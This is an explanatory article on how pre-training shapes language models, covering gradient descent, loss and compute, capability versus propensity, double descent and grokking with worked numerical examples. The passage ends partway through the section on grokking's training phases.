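# Double Descent, Grokking and Scaling Laws: How Pre-training Shapes What a Model Can Do and How It Behaves

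## What training does and how it is measured

Double descent, grokking and scaling laws are three patterns in how artificial neural networks learn. In double descent, a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows or trains for longer. In grokking, a network begins to handle new data correctly long after it has memorised its training data. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a network's error to its size, the amount of training data and the computation used to train it. All three matter for large language models, the networks behind chat assistants and coding agents. These models usually get most of their training in a long first stage called pre-training. Much of what the finished model can do, and some of how it behaves, comes from this stage.

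### Parameters, gradients and the learning rate

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers, using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The input passes through layers of simple units ("neurons"). Each unit adds up signals from the previous layer, and a parameter called a "weight" sets the strength of each connection. Training determines what the layers detect, without anyone specifying it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in an image network, early layers may come to detect edges and deeper ones faces, because those features proved useful during training. Most current language models are transformers, a design in which an "attention" mechanism determines which parts of the input matter most for interpreting each word.

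Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. At each step, gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly on its own (the gradient), then moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ is the parameters, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

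Suppose a model has one parameter w and its loss is (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3. At w = 0 the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update moves w to 0.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. A learning rate of 1.1 would instead move w past 3 to 6.6 and raise the loss to 12.96.

In practice, training computes the gradient on a small random batch of data, so every step is slightly off. Large steps make fast progress early on, but late in training they keep the parameters from settling into a good solution. Developers therefore lower the learning rate as training proceeds, which they call decay. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full schedule for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the learning rate climbed over 2,000 steps to a peak of 0.0006, then followed a cosine curve down to about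 a tenth of that. Each batch held about 8 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), so 5.5 trillion tokens of pre-training took about 690,000 steps.

### Fitting the data and generalising from it

A low training loss is weak evidence that a network will do well on new data, because with enough parameters it can memorise its training examples. Researchers therefore measure the error on a test set, which is data held back from training. A model overfits when it reduces its training error by fitting accidents of the training data, such as mislabelled examples and random noise, and so does worse on the test set.

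Classical statistics has a standard account of this. Imagine collecting many training sets from the same source and fitting the same kind of model to each. The average squared error on new data then splits exactly into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much the predictions scatter from one training set to the next. A straight line through curved data has high bias and low variance. A wiggly curve through the same points has low bias but high variance, because it changes shape with every new sample. As a modeller adds parameters, bias should fall and variance should rise, so test error should trace a U, with the best model in the middle. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes this as the conventional wisdom, which made the behaviour of modern networks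 look odd.

Squared error can always be split into bias and variance, by algebra. The U-shaped curve of test error also requires variance to keep rising with the parameter count, which need not happen. Parameter count is a rather poor measure of how complicated a fitted function is. A sine wave with only two adjustable numbers, height and frequency, can pass through a great many data points if its frequency is high enough.

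Weight decay is an old remedy for overfitting that penalises the size of the parameters rather than reducing their number. It adds a term (λ/2)Σw² to the loss, where the sum runs over the parameters and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Under gradient descent with learning rate η, this multiplies every parameter by (1 − ηλ) at each step, on top of the usual update, so a weight shrinks towards zero unless the gradient of the original loss counteracts the decay.

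Weight decay is one source of inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates this with polynomials. If the data lie on a straight line, a high-degree polynomial can pass through every point in many ways, most of which swing widely between the points. If a penalty that grows with the degree of each term is added, the fitting procedure produces the straight line, because it fits perfectly and has the smallest penalty, although the other curves are still possible. Wilson compared second-degree, fifteenth-degree and penalised fifteenth-degree polynomials on three problems with training sets of varying size. The penalised version matched or beat the others throughout.

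The result depends on the choice of penalty. Weight decay amounts to penalising all the coefficients equally, which does not favour simple curves in the same way, and Wilson blames that choice for a well-known textbook demonstration that polynomials of intermediate degree are best. The useful question about a large network is therefore which of the many possible solutions training will find. The penalty determines this for polynomials, but a transformer's preference comes from the architecture, optimiser, learning rate and data order as well as any explicit penalty, and nobody can reduce it to a simple formula.

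### Next-token prediction and its loss

In pre-training, a language model reads text and, at each position, assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position, called the cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next in the text.

If the model assigns probability 0.25 to the true token, the loss is −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39 nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit, and 1.39 nats are 2 bits. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity, here exactly 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Training lowers the average loss over many positions. For three true tokens with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9, the losses are 1.39, 0.69 and 0.11, the average is 0.73 and the perplexity is about 2.1. Confident mistakes produce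 large losses, such as 6.9 nats when the true token has probability 0.001.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that guessed uniformly would start with a loss of 10.8 nats per token. No model can reach zero, because even a perfect reader could not fully predict how a text continues. Small differences in loss matter, since a drop of 0.1 nats raises the probability a model gives the correct token by about 10 per cent on (geometric) average across all the text it reads.

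Losses in nats per token are not directly comparable between models with different tokenisers, because the loss depends on how the tokeniser splits the text. In tests of small models, Ettinger and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the loss on a correct answer by the number of bytes in it. The loss also depends on which text is used to measure it. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens for testing. In much large-scale pre-training, though, the model sees most text only once, so the loss on each new batch is already close to the loss on unseen data. Classical overfitting requires repeated text, or a model large enough to memorise text after seeing it once.

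### From base model to assistant

Olmo 3 is a useful example of the stages of training because its developers released the data and the checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters) along the way. Pre-training of the 32-billion-parameter model used 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, code and other text. Mid-training then used 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it mathematics, code and question answering. After that, an extension stage trained the model to handle long documents, using another 100 billion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text and has not yet been trained specifically to act as an assistant.

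Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the mid-training data to prepare the model for the next stage of training. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that MiniCPM's developers also mixed instruction-style data into mid-training. A behaviour already present in a base model may therefore come from a late and quite small slice of curated data rather than from the mass of internet text.

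Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually by three methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction, with the same loss, on example conversations and worked solutions.
- Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to one prompt, a better and a worse, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the common version.
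- In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rewards or penalises them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. The score may reflect human judgements, or it may come from an automatic check, for instance whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests.

The order of training stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares several open models stage by stage. OLMo 2 went through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order, while Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO and had an additional final alignment stage. One branch of Olmo 3 skips fine-tuning and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

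Pre-training takes up most of the computing time in training. For Olmo 3 32B, the base stages took about 47 days and the first round of post-training about 9, on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. The developers later ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors to get an improved version. However, the time a stage takes is a weak guide to how much it influences the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

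The lowest pre-training loss does not guarantee the best assistant. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters with several learning-rate schedules. Holding the rate constant after warm-up gave a higher loss than the best decaying schedule, by 0.07 for the smaller model and 0.13 for the larger. After fine-tuning, the ranking reversed, and the constant-rate models scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher on an average of three benchmarks. The first margin is slight, but the reversal appeared again when the team added a mid-training stage, with margins of 0.8 and 1.1 points. Their explanation is that decay leads the parameters into a sharper minimum, where small changes raise the loss quickly, which makes the model harder to adapt.

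### Counting compute

Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For a standard transformer with N parameters trained on D tokens,

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues derive the 6 by counting the operations needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Computing the gradient takes about twice as many, 4N, for a total of 6N. The estimate omits the part of the attention mechanism whose computation grows with the length of the text, which is minor unless the text is long relative to the width of the network. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, N should count only that fraction.

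For the pre-training of Olmo 3 32B this gives 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations. The later base stages add around 5 per cent. The EU's AI Act uses the same quantity and presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. Olmo 3 32B is below that threshold by a factor of nine or ten. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act, discusses this threshold. In one of the Commission's examples, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² operations, which matches the formula.

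### Capability and propensity

A model's capabilities are what it can do, while its propensities are what it tends to do when more than one course is open. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the most productive allocation and still assign responsibilities unfairly because of age or gender bias. A test of its planning ability on cases where age and gender play no part would miss this bias.

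Capability and propensity also need different measurements. More capability never hurts on a task that calls for it, whereas a propensity can be too weak or too strong. For example, a model might be offered $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, or a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15 against $10 and $5, but a timid model would choose the first and a reckless one the third. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore model success as most likely when a propensity falls within a certain range. They pushed six families of language models towards one extreme or the other on traits such as risk aversion, and found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks. Capability and propensity together predicted better than either did alone. Because the researchers induced the tendencies themselves and used easy questions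 written for the purpose, the experiment provides more evidence about whether propensities can be measured than about which ones models acquire in ordinary training.

The European Commission's code makes the same distinction, listing the capability to deceive and the tendency to use capabilities for deception under separate headings.

Tests of a finished model help predict its behaviour, but they cover only the situations that the testers thought of. A training curve, which plots the loss or a test score against training steps, also shows when an ability or tendency appeared, and therefore which data might have produced it and whether more training would be likely to change it. Kaplan and colleagues could roughly predict the loss of a much longer run from the early part of its curve. However, the loss is an average over all tokens, so behaviour in a rare situation can change considerably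 while the loss hardly changes.

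## Double descent: test error that rises and then falls again

Test error follows the classical U-shaped curve only if variance keeps rising as a model gains parameters. In linear regression, variance rises until the model can fit its training data exactly, then falls. A short formula gives the whole curve in this case, so linear regression is the best place to see why double descent happens.

### The curve in linear regression

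Suppose each of n training samples consists of p numbers (features) and a response, and the response is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise with variance σ². Linear regression estimates the p weights. If p is less than n, no set of weights fits every response exactly, and least squares picks the weights that come closest. If p equals n, exactly one set of weights fits, barring coincidences such as duplicate samples. This is the interpolation threshold, the point at which a model can just fit its training data exactly. If p is greater than n, infinitely many sets of weights fit.

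At the threshold, the fit is very sensitive to noise. With one sample, one feature x = 0.1, and noise of 1 in the response, the only weight that fits differs from the true weight by 1/0.1 = 10. With 100 samples and 100 features, some combination of the features nearly always varies very little across the samples, and least squares estimates its weight by dividing noise by a number close to zero. With 1,000 samples and the same 100 features, every combination varies enough for the noise to average out.

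Past the threshold, many sets of weights fit the training data exactly. The standard choice is the minimum-norm solution, the fit whose squared weights have the smallest sum. If a sample has two features, both equal to 1, and a response of 2, then weights of 2 and 0 fit it, and so do 5 and −3, but the minimum-norm solution is 1 and 1. Extra features spread the response, including its noise, over more and smaller weights. With one sample and 100 features of typical size 1, noise of 1 adds only about 0.01 to the total squared error of the weights.

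Gradient descent finds this solution by default if the weights start at zero. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) explains that each update adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights stay in the space those inputs span, which contains only one exact fit. In Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019), for example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 fitted by gradient descent passes through every training point and still follows the true curve closely.

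Hastie and colleagues worked out the risk for large n and p when the features are independent and have equal variance ("isotropic" features). Risk here means the average squared gap between the prediction and the noise-free response on new data. With γ = p/n, and r² for the sum of the squared true weights,

risk = σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

risk = r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

The σ² terms are variance and the r² term is squared bias. Bias appears past the threshold because n samples can determine the weights in only n directions out of p, and the minimum-norm solution puts zero in all the others. At γ = 2 it misses half of the signal. For σ² = 1 and r² = 5 the formula gives:

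| γ (parameters per sample) | Squared bias | Variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

The second descent here only brings the risk down to about 3.47, at γ ≈ 1.8 past the threshold. The risk then climbs back towards 5, which is the risk of ignoring the data and always predicting zero. A model with half as many parameters as samples has a risk of 1, so double descent does not by itself imply that bigger models are better.

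The table, read from the bottom up, also shows the effect of adding data while the number of features stays fixed. Going from γ = 2 to γ = 1.1 means collecting nearly twice as many samples, and the risk triples. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this sample-wise version of double descent.

For the second descent to reach a lower risk than the first, the extra features have to contribute something. In the table they do not, because the model contains every relevant feature at every γ, and increasing γ only spreads the same total signal over more of them. Hastie and colleagues consider two changes. In the first, the model is misspecified: the response also depends on features the model lacks, and each added feature captures some of what was missing. They let the missing share of the signal shrink as (1 + γ)^(−a). With a = 1 and the same σ² and r² as before, the risk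 is at least 5 everywhere below the threshold but falls to about 4.6 around γ = 5, so the larger model does slightly better.

In the second, each feature is a noisy reading of a small number of hidden quantities that determine the response (20 in the plotted examples), so more features help average out the noise. Past the threshold, the risk falls as γ grows and is lowest as γ goes to infinity, as people see in neural networks. The resemblance is suggestive, but the mathematical link between such linear models and networks holds only for "lazy" training, in which the parameters hardly move from their starting values. Real networks learn their features, and Hastie and colleagues say this could change the results considerably.

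### From random features to trained networks

The term "double descent" comes from Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. Their main experiment stays close to regression: they used a two-layer network with a random, frozen first layer and trained only the output weights, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. As they added random features, test error first fell, then rose to a sharp peak at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum, and the limit of infinitely many features performed best.

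The size of the weights peaked at the same place and then shrank, as the minimum-norm argument predicts. In a smaller demonstration, Belkin and colleagues fitted ten data points with 40 random features and then with 4,000. Both curves passed through all ten points, but the norm of the weights fell from about 695 to 159 and the second curve was visibly smoother. In their account, larger models do better because they include smoother functions that fit the data exactly, and smoothness suits most real data.

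They then trained both layers of a network on 4,000 digits. With ten output values per image, the network had 40,000 numbers to fit, and test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or only about 50 hidden units. Small networks often get stuck in poor solutions, so below the threshold they started each network from the trained weights of the next smaller one. Without that step, the results varied much more from run to run, but the peak was still discernible.

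Belkin and colleagues suggest that the curve had escaped notice because the peak is narrow, and because regularisation and early stopping (ending training when the error on held-out data stops improving) both hide it. Some researchers had already seen it, however. Vallet and colleagues observed the same behaviour in minimum-norm regression in 1989, and Wilson points to work by Manfred Opper from about three decades ago. Loog and colleagues collected these earlier observations in a 2020 note on the "prehistory" of double descent. The new claim in 2018 was that the curve is general, supported by evidence from images, speech and text, and from decision trees as well as networks.

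### Model size, training time and data

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) studied double descent in networks that people used in practice. They trained ResNet-18s (a standard image classifier), five-layer convolutional networks and transformers, and varied the size of each by changing the width of its layers. Most of the image experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, or CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. In many runs they added label noise, giving each training image a random wrong label with a probability of 5 to 20 per cent and keeping that label throughout training.

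In the model-wise version, they trained ResNets of increasing width for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data) with 15 per cent label noise. Test error fell, rose to a peak around the width at which training error approached zero, then fell again as width increased to the standard 64. Without label noise, test error only plateaued on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it peaked even with clean labels. More label noise, more training data and data augmentation (random crops and flips of the images) all make the training set harder to fit. Each moved the interpolation threshold towards larger models, and the peak moved with it, which is better evidence for the threshold's role than a peak in any single curve.

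Epoch-wise double descent occurs in a single network over the course of training. With 20 per cent label noise, a large ResNet's test error fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and fell again with further training. For a medium-sized network that could only just fit the data, test error followed the classical U-shaped curve, so stopping early was best. For a small network that never got near zero training error, more training always helped. At 10 per cent noise, a large network's final test error could be lower than its first minimum. Every epoch-wise case in the paper's summary of results involved label noise, and none of the noise-free settings tested showed the effect.

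In the sample-wise version, more data can make a model worse. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers to translate German into English on 4,000 and on 18,000 samples. Over a range of model sizes, the models trained on 18,000 samples had higher test loss. More data lowers the error curve but also shifts its peak toward larger models, so a model that was well past the threshold with 4,000 samples can be right at it with 18,000. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the two effects roughly cancelled over a range of model sizes, where four times as much data brought no improvement.

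To cover all three versions of double descent, the paper defines effective model complexity (EMC) as the largest number of samples on which a training procedure reaches, on average, approximately zero training error. EMC depends on the whole training procedure. Widening the network or training it longer raises EMC, while noisier labels lower it. The paper hypothesizes that raising EMC reduces test error when EMC is well below or well above the actual number of samples, but may increase test error when the two are close. EMC rises past the sample count as width or the number of epochs increases, and ends up below it as data is added.

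The hypothesis is a useful way to organise the results, but it is imprecise. The paper counts a training error of up to 0.1 as "approximately zero" by rule of thumb, and it does not specify how wide the dangerous zone is. The only way to find the EMC is to train the model, so the hypothesis mostly explains peaks that have already been found. It does predict that early stopping should remove double descent, because stopping early keeps the EMC below the sample count. This happened in most of the experiments, but ResNets on CIFAR-100 with clean labels were an exception.

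### What the wrong labels do

Many of these experiments use label noise, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that double descent is not an artefact of it. In their view, noise stands in for difficulty, and the test-error curve would look the same if the wrong labels came from a deterministic rule too complicated for the network to learn. This fits the regression result, where signal from missing features increases the variance exactly as noise does. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also found that label noise strengthens the peak and shifts it to the right, and that deep networks do not always have a peak at the threshold.

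Epoch-wise double descent appears to depend more on label noise. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), one of several attempts to explain double descent and grokking together, induced it by training with noisy labels. When the training was repeated with clean labels, the second descent and its internal signs disappeared. In the noisy-label run, the network's internal representation of the images got worse while test accuracy fell, so the damage was not confined to the final layer that produces the answer.

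It is now fairly clear that networks learn the general pattern in their training data before they memorise wrong labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) followed fully connected networks trained with 20 to 80 per cent of the labels corrupted. At epoch 5, the networks gave the correct class for 96 per cent of the mislabelled training examples at the lowest noise level and 83 per cent at the highest, and they had memorised at most 3 per cent of the wrong labels. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. Memorisation began around epoch 10 to 12 and was half complete by about epoch 20, while test accuracy declined. Networks learn the general pattern first because many examples support it, whereas they have to fit each wrong label separately.

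It is harder to explain why accuracy then recovers even though the model still remembers the wrong labels. Theorists use the term benign overfitting when a model fits its training data exactly, errors included, and still predicts well. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30 per cent label noise. The largest, with six hidden layers, learned only the clean examples for the first 100 epochs. From epoch 100 to about 7,000, it fitted the wrong labels and its test loss rose. The loss then fell until epoch 100,000. The two smaller networks never had a second descent, even after a million epochs.

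Kubo and colleagues compared the network's internal activity for correctly labelled and mislabelled images of the same class, such as frogs. In the later layers, the two patterns became more distinct during training, and correctly classified test images produced activity similar to that of the correctly labelled group. The network in effect represented the mislabelled images separately, where they interfered less with new ones. This could explain the second descent, although the medium-sized network separated the two groups about as well as the largest and had no second descent. (Its test loss had not risen much, so there was less to recover from.) All three networks fitted the clean and noisy labels to a similar degree, so an exact fit is not enough to make overfitting benign either.

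### Tuned penalties and a different way to count parameters

Most of the striking double descent curves come from models with little or no regularisation. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) studied regression with a tuned ridge penalty, the counterpart of weight decay. They proved that with isotropic Gaussian features and the best penalty strength, more data never raises the expected test error. They also proved a similar result for model size, for models trained on a random projection of the inputs.

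The penalty limits the noise in exactly the weak directions that cause the peak. Suppose the data vary by an amount s (a singular value of the data matrix) along some combination of features. Plain least squares multiplies the noise variance there by 1/s², which grows without bound as s approaches zero. With the penalty, the factor becomes s²/(s² + λ)², which goes to zero. The best λ in this setting is pσ²/r², whatever the number of samples. In the running example with σ² = 1 and r² = 5, tuning λ lowers the risk from 10.45 to about 2.0 at γ = 1.1 and from 3.5 to 3.1 at γ = 2, and makes almost no difference at γ = 10. With λ tuned, adding data reduces the risk at every step from γ = 10 down to γ = 0.5.

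The guarantee does not extend to all data. The same paper constructs a dataset, with non-Gaussian features and noise that varies from sample to sample, on which more data can hurt even with the best λ. For convolutional networks, the evidence is experimental, and a tuned penalty removed the peak in the cases the team tried. An untuned penalty may not remove it. In the 2019 experiments, a convolutional network trained with weight decay and 20 per cent label noise still showed both model-wise and epoch-wise double descent. A developer who tunes regularisation on held-out data will seldom see a large peak, though.

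A more radical objection is that parameter count is the wrong horizontal axis. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examines the experiments by Belkin and colleagues that did not use neural networks. In the decision-tree experiment, the experimenters first increased the parameter count by adding leaves to a single tree. Once the tree fitted the data exactly, it could grow no further, so they then increased the count by averaging more trees. The error curve turned down where they switched methods. Curth and colleagues moved or removed the peak by switching earlier.

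Curth and colleagues make the same case for regression. Past the threshold, finding the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to compressing the p features into n combinations without using the responses, then running ordinary least squares on those combinations. The number of fitted quantities therefore stays at n however large p becomes, and extra features only improve the combinations. They also define an effective number of parameters based on how much each prediction depends on individual training responses. For a method that averages the k nearest training examples, this number is n/k, so more averaging means lower complexity. When they measure the effective number of parameters on new inputs, it rises up to the threshold and then falls, and plotting test error against it gives an ordinary U-shaped curve.

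This argument seems decisive for trees, because the original curve joined two different kinds of model. For regression it is more of a reinterpretation. Someone who adds features one at a time can vary only the number of features and will still run into the peak, whatever the axis is called. The effective number of parameters is also available only after fitting, so it can't be used to predict the peak in advance. The argument does establish that double descent gives no reason to abandon the idea that excessive complexity hurts prediction.

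Curth and colleagues did not study deep networks, but *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) applied their measure to neural networks on CIFAR-10 and found the same pattern, with the effective number of parameters on test inputs falling past the threshold. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) proposed a different measure, effective dimensionality, which roughly counts the directions in parameter space that the data determine. It tracked test performance well among networks with near-zero training loss. Curth and colleagues object that it does not fall past the threshold in linear regression and so cannot explain the simplest case. Researchers have not yet agreed on a replacement for the parameter count.

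### When the exact fit is the wrong answer

Large diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, start to reproduce their training images, and the second descent does not prevent this. One might expect them to overfit benignly, because their training is a regression problem in which the network receives an image with added noise and has to predict the noise.

Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) explain the difference in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*. Each of n training images appears with m different samples of noise, so there are nm noisy examples to fit. In a random-features model that they solved exactly, the test loss peaks when the number of random features, p, equals nm rather than n, though it starts to rise much earlier, at p = n. After the peak, the variance falls, as it does in regression, but the bias keeps growing, and the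 loss settles above its first minimum.

The bias grows because, over many noise samples, the function with the lowest training loss pulls any noisy input back to the nearest training images. Training favours smooth exact fits, as in the benign cases, but here the smoothest exact fit is a memorised copy of the training set. Urfin and colleagues call this malign overfitting, and extra capacity brings the model closer to it.

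They tested the theory on image networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters, trained on small greyscale photographs of faces. Test loss peaked roughly where the number of parameters equalled the number of noisy pixels to predict, which is about 17 million for 2,048 images with 8 noise samples each. Diffusion models are ordinarily trained with about 2,000 noise samples per image, which puts the peak at far more parameters than the networks have, so developers see only a test loss that rises with size. With early stopping, test loss instead fell steadily as the networks grew, and a large network stopped in time beat every smaller one trained to the end. A separate measure of image quality still showed double descent, and the experiments cover only one dataset and networks much smaller than commercial ones.

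### Why language-model pre-training rarely shows the curve

Scaling studies of language models, including that of Kaplan and colleagues, generally show test loss falling steadily with model size. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping and similar regularisation may account for this steady fall. Training on each text only once is an extreme form of early stopping, because the model never revisits an example to finish fitting it. The effective model complexity of this procedure stays far below the number of samples, however large the network is.

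The ratio of data to parameters also suggests that Olmo 3 32B was far from the threshold. It had about 170 pre-training tokens for every parameter, and putting γ = 1/170 into the regression formula gives a variance of 0.6 per cent of σ². A transformer is not a linear regression and neighbouring tokens are not independent samples, so this figure is only a rough indication of the distance. Belkin and colleagues made a similar calculation for ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs in a thousand classes. Fitting it exactly might take a billion parameters, more than many of the networks trained on it had, so they considered the classical U-shaped curve the better guide there.

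The transformer architecture does not prevent double descent. Nakkiran and colleagues trained translation transformers for 80,000 steps on at most 200,000 sentences, so the models saw the same data many times, and they found peaks in test loss even with clean data. A language model that repeatedly sees part of its training text can also show double descent.

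## Grokking: a network that generalises long after it has memorised

Many passes over a small dataset can also produce grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported the effect in small transformers that learned to fill in arithmetic tables.

### Filling in a table from half of its entries

The tables used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 97, for example, 90 + 10 is 3. Each number was an abstract symbol, so the network's input contained no digits and no information that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on a random share of the table and tested it on the rest.

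In their best-known run, the network learned division modulo 97 from half of the table. It fitted that half in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and approached 100 per cent only near step 1,000,000. At the team's standard batch size of 512 equations, a million steps is about 110,000 passes through the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the grokking delay as the time to reach good test performance divided by the time to fit the training set. In this run, the delay is about 1,000. Test loss rose between about step 100 and step 100,000 and then fell, much like epoch-wise double descent, but the data had no wrong labels.

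The delay depended heavily on how much of the table the network trained on. When training used 25 to 30 per cent of a table of permutations of five objects, removing a further 1 per cent of the table lengthened the median time to 99 per cent test accuracy by 40 to 50 per cent. Reaching that accuracy with 25 per cent of the table would therefore take five to eight times as long as with 30 per cent. With larger shares, training and test accuracy tended to rise together, so there was little grokking. For a few operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network did not generalise within 100,000 steps even when it trained on 95 per cent of the table.

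Weight decay helped more than any other change the team tried. On the permutation table, it more than halved the data needed compared with most alternatives. However, the million-step division run used no weight decay, because the researchers wanted to show how late generalisation can begin. Any explanation of grokking that relies on weight decay also has to account for this run.

### How a network adds modulo 113

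Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay, and it generalised after about 10,000 epochs. Its weights turned out to implement addition as rotation around a circle:

1. The input layer converts each number a into the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, the frequency. This places the number on a circle.
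2. The middle layers add the two angles, using the identities cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This is largest, at 1, when c is the correct sum.
4. The output layer adds up these scores for several frequencies.

Modulo 7, for example, one step around the circle is 360/7 ≈ 51.4°. To add 5 and 4, the network would place 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The cosines are −0.22 and −0.90, and the sines are −0.97 and −0.43. The identities give a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22 and a sine of (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97. The angle with that cosine and sine is 102.9°, which is two steps around the circle and matches 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7.

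| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Scores for k = 1, 2 and 3 added | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the neighbours 1 and 3 score fairly close to the right answer. The other frequencies order the numbers differently around the circle, so when the wrong answers are added up across frequencies, their scores cancel out, while the right answer scores 1 at every frequency. Using several frequencies matters more modulo 113, where the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores about 0.998.

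The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in its outputs. Deleting any one of the five from the outputs raised the loss sharply, whereas deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. These deletions are the best evidence that the network uses the algorithm, since the weights might have contained periodic patterns that didn't affect the outputs.

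### Gradual learning behind a sudden jump

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a visible jump. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the outputs, and it measures how well the rotation method works on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed from the outputs. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers, which are spread over all the frequencies.

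The measures divide training into three phases:

- **Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400).** Training loss and excluded loss both fall, while test loss and restricted loss remain high.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Training and test loss barely move, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall. The network is gradually shifting from memorised answers to the rotation circuit. (A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation.)
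- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** Weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution, and test loss suddenly drops.

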